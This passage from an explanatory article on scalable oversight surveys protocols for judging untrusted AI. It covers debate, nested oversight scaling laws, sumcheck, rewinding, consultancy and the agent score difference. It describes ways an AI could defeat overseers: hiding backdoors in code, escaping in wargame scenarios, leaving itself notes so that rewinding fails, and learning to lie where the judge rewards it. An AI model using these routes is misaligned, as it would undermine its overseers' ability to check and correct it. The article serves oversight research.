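A critic could also audit a model trained by amplification. In the invoice example, X would classify all the invoices as genuine, and a critic would earn a reward for leading the auditor to a fake. The auditor could then correct errors in X's training data without expanding all 11,111 nodes. But if the critic is a copy of X, it may miss the same fakes.

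Prover-estimator debate is another kind of hybrid, because its critic estimates the answers to sub-questions much as copies of X would. It drops the original debate protocol's exchange of arguments and counterarguments. UK AISI's list of open problems includes whether a new protocol could restore counterarguments, and possibly cross-examination, while still avoiding obfuscated arguments.

### The odds of success along a chain of overseers

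Leike and colleagues leave open whether the mistakes of one agent cause larger mistakes in the next. They argue that if the errors stay bounded, one could show by induction that the whole chain is aligned, starting from the agent that the user can evaluate unaided. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) give a numerical model of how failures could add up. In what they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

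They treat each step as a game between the overseer and a model trying to defeat it. The chance of success depends on their Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength from chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and if it is 400 points behind, it wins one time in eleven.

Engels and colleagues give each model a general rating, based on how people compare chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for playing overseer and adversary in a particular game. They assume that, as the general rating increases, the game rating stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays as well as possible. They tested this by having language models write programs to play a game in which players take turns counting up by one to four numbers,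 and whoever says "21" wins. The ratings roughly followed the expected shape and levelled off among the models that had found the perfect strategy of saying 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 whenever possible.

The chance that a whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final model is 1,000 general points above the first overseer, each extra general point adds one point to both game ratings, and the first overseer and the final adversary have equal game ratings. Overseeing the final model directly then succeeds 50% of the time. With six equal steps, each overseer is 833 points ahead of its adversary and wins 99.2% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time. A seventh step would make success slightly less likely, because it adds another chance to fail. If the adversary has the advantage at equal general ability, a single step appears to be best.

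Engels and colleagues then measured the ratings of real models in four games and calculated the best chain for a final model whose general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
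| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The slopes of the ratings are more encouraging. On a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth the ratings of both judges and debaters were mostly flat. In Backdoor Code, the adversary gained more from general ability than the overseer did, because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor. These working backdoors were no harder to detect.

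The model's weakest assumption for recursive reward modelling is that the steps are independent. In the invoice example, all five agents inherit the same blind spot from A₁, so multiplying five separate probabilities of success would give the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies could make errors compound or shrink. They measured only single steps and prompted the adversaries to misbehave. The calculation also assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once its own overseer has won, but catching a model in a game of Mafia is weak evidence that it can be trusted to oversee another.

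## Comparison with oversight through a single AI

Debate works only if a capable AI helps the judge whenever the proposer lies. This assumption is awkward because developers need oversight most when they do not know whether they can trust any of their models. Theorists have therefore returned to an older arrangement, in which a judge questions a single untrusted AI.

### Catching a lie without a critic

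In an interactive proof with one prover, the proposer makes a claim and the judge tests it with random questions. Suppose the proposer claims that "x or y" is true for three of the four settings of x and y. Written as arithmetic, the formula is x + y − xy. The standard method, called sumcheck, goes like this:

1. The proposer sends an expression for the number of true settings at each value of x, here x + 1. The judge checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3.
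2. The judge picks a random number for x, say 5, where the expression equals 6. The proposer must now show that, with x = 5, the formula's values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 6. It sends 5 − 4y, whose values are 5 and 1.
3. The judge picks a random number for y, say 7, where this expression equals −23. It then puts 5 and 7 into the original formula and also gets −23.

A proposer who claims four true settings could send 2x + 1 in the first step, because its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4. But this expression agrees with x + 1 only at x = 0. If the judge picks any other x, the proposer must defend a second false claim, which the judge's final calculation will almost certainly contradict. With 100 variables, 100 such rounds replace about 10³⁰ evaluations.

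However, the judge has to evaluate the formula at 5 and 7, which is impossible if a person's judgement forms part of it. A critic removes this difficulty. If the proposer claims that two settings with x = 0 make the formula true, the critic picks that half and then the setting where x and y are both 0, which the judge can check directly. The critic knows where the lie is, so it needs no access to the inner workings of human judgement.

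Oversight through a single AI, with no critic, cannot replace debate in every case. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no one-prover method can efficiently check every computation that consults a black box. For example, if the result depends on a million answers all being right, a judge without a critic has to check all of them.

### Computations that survive some wrong answers

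*How to Avoid Debate* therefore restricts the computations. A computation is *ε-robust* if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer can change which questions come later, so each answer is judged against the question actually asked. This condition serves much the same purpose as low fractional block sensitivity does in debate.

The definition also requires robustness on every possible input. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the result of a majority vote stays the same despite up to 16 errors. If exactly 50 do, a single error can change it. A plain majority vote therefore fails the condition when the input can describe any field of research, because the papers in some fields could be almost evenly split.

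The simplest of the paper's protocols uses cryptography:

1. The proposer carries out the whole computation and lists every question for people, with its answer. It sends the judge a hash of this list, a short fingerprint that makes it infeasible to change an entry later.
2. The proposer proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint that leads to the claimed result. The proof is an ordinary cryptographic one and requires no human answers.
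3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. The proposer reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to people.

If the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. With ε at 10%, a judge who asks 20 questions has at most a 12% chance of missing every wrong answer, however long the list is. Repeating the protocol lowers this chance.

But an honest proposer needs accurate answers. If it predicts what people would say and is wrong 1% of the time, at least one of the 20 checks will fail in 18% of runs. The computation would tolerate those errors, but the judge rejects after a single mismatch.

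The cryptographic protocol is sound only against proposers limited to polynomial time. Two other protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* also work against unlimited proposers, but they take more of the judge's time. Part of that time grows with ε × ℓ × D, where ℓ is the number of oracle questions and D is the depth of the circuit. The judge can reduce this part by treating the computation as less robust than it is, but this requires more questions. For a million oracle questions, treating the computation as 0.1% robust instead of 10% robust makes this part 100 times smaller and the number of questions 100 times larger.

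Robustness is unnecessary if the oracle's answers are given by a low-degree polynomial that the judge can query at any point. One query is then enough, for the same reason that one random point exposes a lie in sumcheck. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody knows how to convert a person's answers.

The judge must also have a description of the computation. The paper leaves open how to check tasks that people could not describe step by step, including many for which they would want a more capable AI.

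### Questioning an AI that cannot remember the last question

An AI differs from the untrusted provers of classical cryptography in that the overseer runs it and can restore it to an earlier state. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use this to replace the fingerprint:

1. The proposer carries out the computation and prepares a long encoded record of it, including the answers to the questions for people. It does not send the record.
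2. The judge saves a snapshot of the AI at this point.
3. To read one symbol of the record, the judge asks for it, then restores the snapshot before asking for another.
4. The judge uses these symbols to check that the record is consistent and to recover a random sample of questions and answers, which it compares with what people say.

The AI answers each question with no memory of the earlier ones, so it cannot adapt its answers to what the judge has already asked. Its replies are therefore as fixed as a written document. Changing one entry changes many symbols in the encoding, so the judge has to read only a few symbols. Cross-examination in debate works on a similar principle.

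The computation has to be ε-robust only on the given input, so a majority vote with 66 supporters qualifies even though a close vote would not. In each run, the judge asks people roughly 1.8/ε questions, or 18 if ε is 10%, and accepts a wrong result with probability at most 1/3. Five runs, which take 90 questions at that ε, reduce this probability to below 1%. The guarantee holds against proposers with unlimited computing power and doesn't rely on cryptography. An honest proposer's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation. The judge must read the whole computation once in advance. After that, its running time depends almost entirely on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. The theorem also assumes that each question for people is very short compared with the computation.

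The guarantee fails if the AI can store anything that the judge does not rewind. An agent that can write to a file or post on a website could leave itself a note about earlier questions. Guan and colleagues also assume that saving and restoring the model uses no resources.

The test of the protocol used handwritten digits and an image classifier like the one that served as judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The computation showed the classifier many random six-pixel views of one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million, the judge's median number of classifier queries stayed between 74 and 80. Compared with running the computation directly at the largest size, the judge took 12% as long and the proposer took about 60 times as long. The chance of accepting a false result was about one in a trillion.

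This experiment measures the resources the protocol uses but gives little evidence that the protocol is useful. The researchers chose 50 images on which the vote was fairly one-sided, and they point out that a judge without a proposer could estimate such a vote by sampling about as many views. In a second test, on an ordinary hash computation without an oracle, rewinding made the proposer 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock, a recent cryptographic proof system. Part of this speedup came from accepting lower security, which is reasonable when a cheating AI gets only one attempt per run.

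### When the judge can play the critic

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that some debates do not need a second AI. If a debate has an honest critic that runs in polynomial time, the judge can run this critic itself, send its objections to the proposer, and then decide as before. This one-prover protocol is as sound as the debate, and an honest proposer still wins because it could already win against any critic.

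Without a critic, the judge has to do the critic's work as well as its own, including asking people the critic's questions. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge of a 1,000-clause contract asks a person about one clause, while the critic works through all of them. A judge working alone would have to ask roughly 1,000 questions. So in that protocol, the second AI saves the judge work but does not let it check anything it could not have checked alone with more effort.

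The same step requires almost nothing extra in the protocol of Li and colleagues, because their critic follows a fixed procedure and asks people no questions. The 293 questions in the example with 66 of 99 papers would therefore be enough for a judge facing a single AI.

The theorem requires one fixed critic that defeats every dishonest proposer, so it does not cover prover-estimator debate. It also excludes debates whose honest critic needs more than polynomial time, such as the original 2018 protocol.

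Chiesa and colleagues use the theorem to study privacy. A drug company might want to prove that a molecule passes certain laboratory tests without revealing its structure. If the tests are a black box, a judge can confirm a result only by submitting the molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no one-prover protocol can keep the input secret for every computation, even if the judge may run for as long as the computation itself. A debate with an efficient critic can be turned into a one-prover protocol, so it has the same limitation.

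Both problems disappear if the oracle signs its answers. A laboratory could attach a digital signature to each result, and the proposer could then prove that it holds a complete set of signed results without showing them. The judge has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to protect its signing key. Signing would not save human labour when people are the oracle, because they would have to give and sign every answer the computation uses, whereas in debate the AI can predict most of those answers.

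| Protocol | Main condition | Dishonest proposer's computing power | Questions the judge asks the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed judgement | An honest critic | Unlimited | A constant number |
| *How to Avoid Debate*, with cryptography | Robust on every input | Polynomial time | 2/ε per run |
| *How to Avoid Debate*, low-degree oracle | The judge can query the polynomial at any number | Polynomial time | 1 |
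| Rewinding | Robust on this input, and nothing escapes the rewinding | Unlimited | About 1.8/ε per run |
| Signed answers | A trustworthy signer | Polynomial time | None about the task |

### One framework for both arrangements

Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* describes debate and one-prover protocols as the same kind of game, played between a judge with limited computing power and one or more stronger provers. A protocol specifies who can send messages to whom, in what order, and what each player gains or loses. In debate, two provers have opposite aims and read each other's messages. The judge is a neural network that learns its strategy, whereas in most debate theorems the rules fix what the judge does.

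Hammond and Adam-Day compare protocols by the class of problems that a judge could decide with perfect provers. With a single message from one AI, the judge could decide problems in NP. A long exchange with one AI extends this to PSPACE, as does debate, and two provers that cannot communicate extend it to NEXP. Guan and colleagues prove that rewinding a single AI gives the judge the same power as questioning several provers that cannot communicate.

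By this measure, one AI is as good as a debate, but only the result for debate still holds when the judge has to consult a black box. The comparison therefore understates what the critic adds when the right answer depends on human judgement.

A judge trained to minimise its average error can fail to learn to reject a rare type of false claim, even if the proposer can produce that type at will. The ordinary definition of soundness covers every false claim, so training would have to concentrate on the judge's worst cases, which are hard to find.

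### Consultancy

Most experiments with a single AI use consultancy, in which a judge can question the AI and then decides whether it is convincing. Unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, the judge follows no prescribed checks.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023, with human judges. In 2024, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues compared it with debate again, and included language models as judges. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) recounts that judges in these studies were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Many errors in the human experiments arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had a reason to point out.

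Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter form of consultancy in which only checks count as evidence. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says. The judge accepts the claim after enough passed checks and rejects it after one failure. The person carrying out a check may make a mistake, unlike the oracle in the other protocols. They prove an upper limit on the chance of ever accepting a false claim, given upper limits on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person makes a mistake. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

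How well oversight through a single AI works depends on the task. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two 100 × 100 matrices. Recomputing the product directly takes a million multiplications of individual numbers. The judge can instead multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes about 30,000 operations and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five such checks miss a wrong product at most about 3% of the time. A person who carries out each check correctly 99% of the time would accept a correct product after five checks about 95% of the time.

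Suppose the AI claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, but one of them fails. A random check has a 1% chance of finding the failure, so the judge needs 299 checks to find it with 95% probability. The same person would then accept a correct schedule only 5% of the time. Checking each requirement once would be better, and if a critic pointed out the one that failed, the judge would need only a single check.

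### Why judge accuracy can mislead

In consultancy, the judge's accuracy depends heavily on how often the experimenters assign the consultant the right answer. If a consultant brings the judge to 80% confidence when it defends a right answer and 70% when it defends a wrong one, the judge always ends up agreeing. The judge is then right in 50% of cases if the consultant defends the right answer half the time, and in 90% if it does so 90% of the time, even though the consultant's incentive to tell the truth is equally weak in both experiments.

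*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), by Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, therefore measures the *agent score difference*, which is the score an AI earns for arguing for the true answer minus the score it earns for arguing for a false one. A negative difference means that the protocol rewards lying. If the score is the judge's confidence in the AI's answer, the difference for this consultant is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. In a debate where the judge ends with 70% confidence in the true answer and 30% in the false one, the difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The consultant is more convincing than the honest debater, but training with the debate's scores would favour honesty much more strongly.

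This measure is closer to the theorems about debate than accuracy is, because those theorems also concern what the debaters earn. Like any average, it can hide exceptions. If honesty earns 0.5 more than lying on 95% of questions and 0.5 less on the other 5%, honesty still earns 0.45 more on average. An AI that can recognise the 5% will learn to lie on them.
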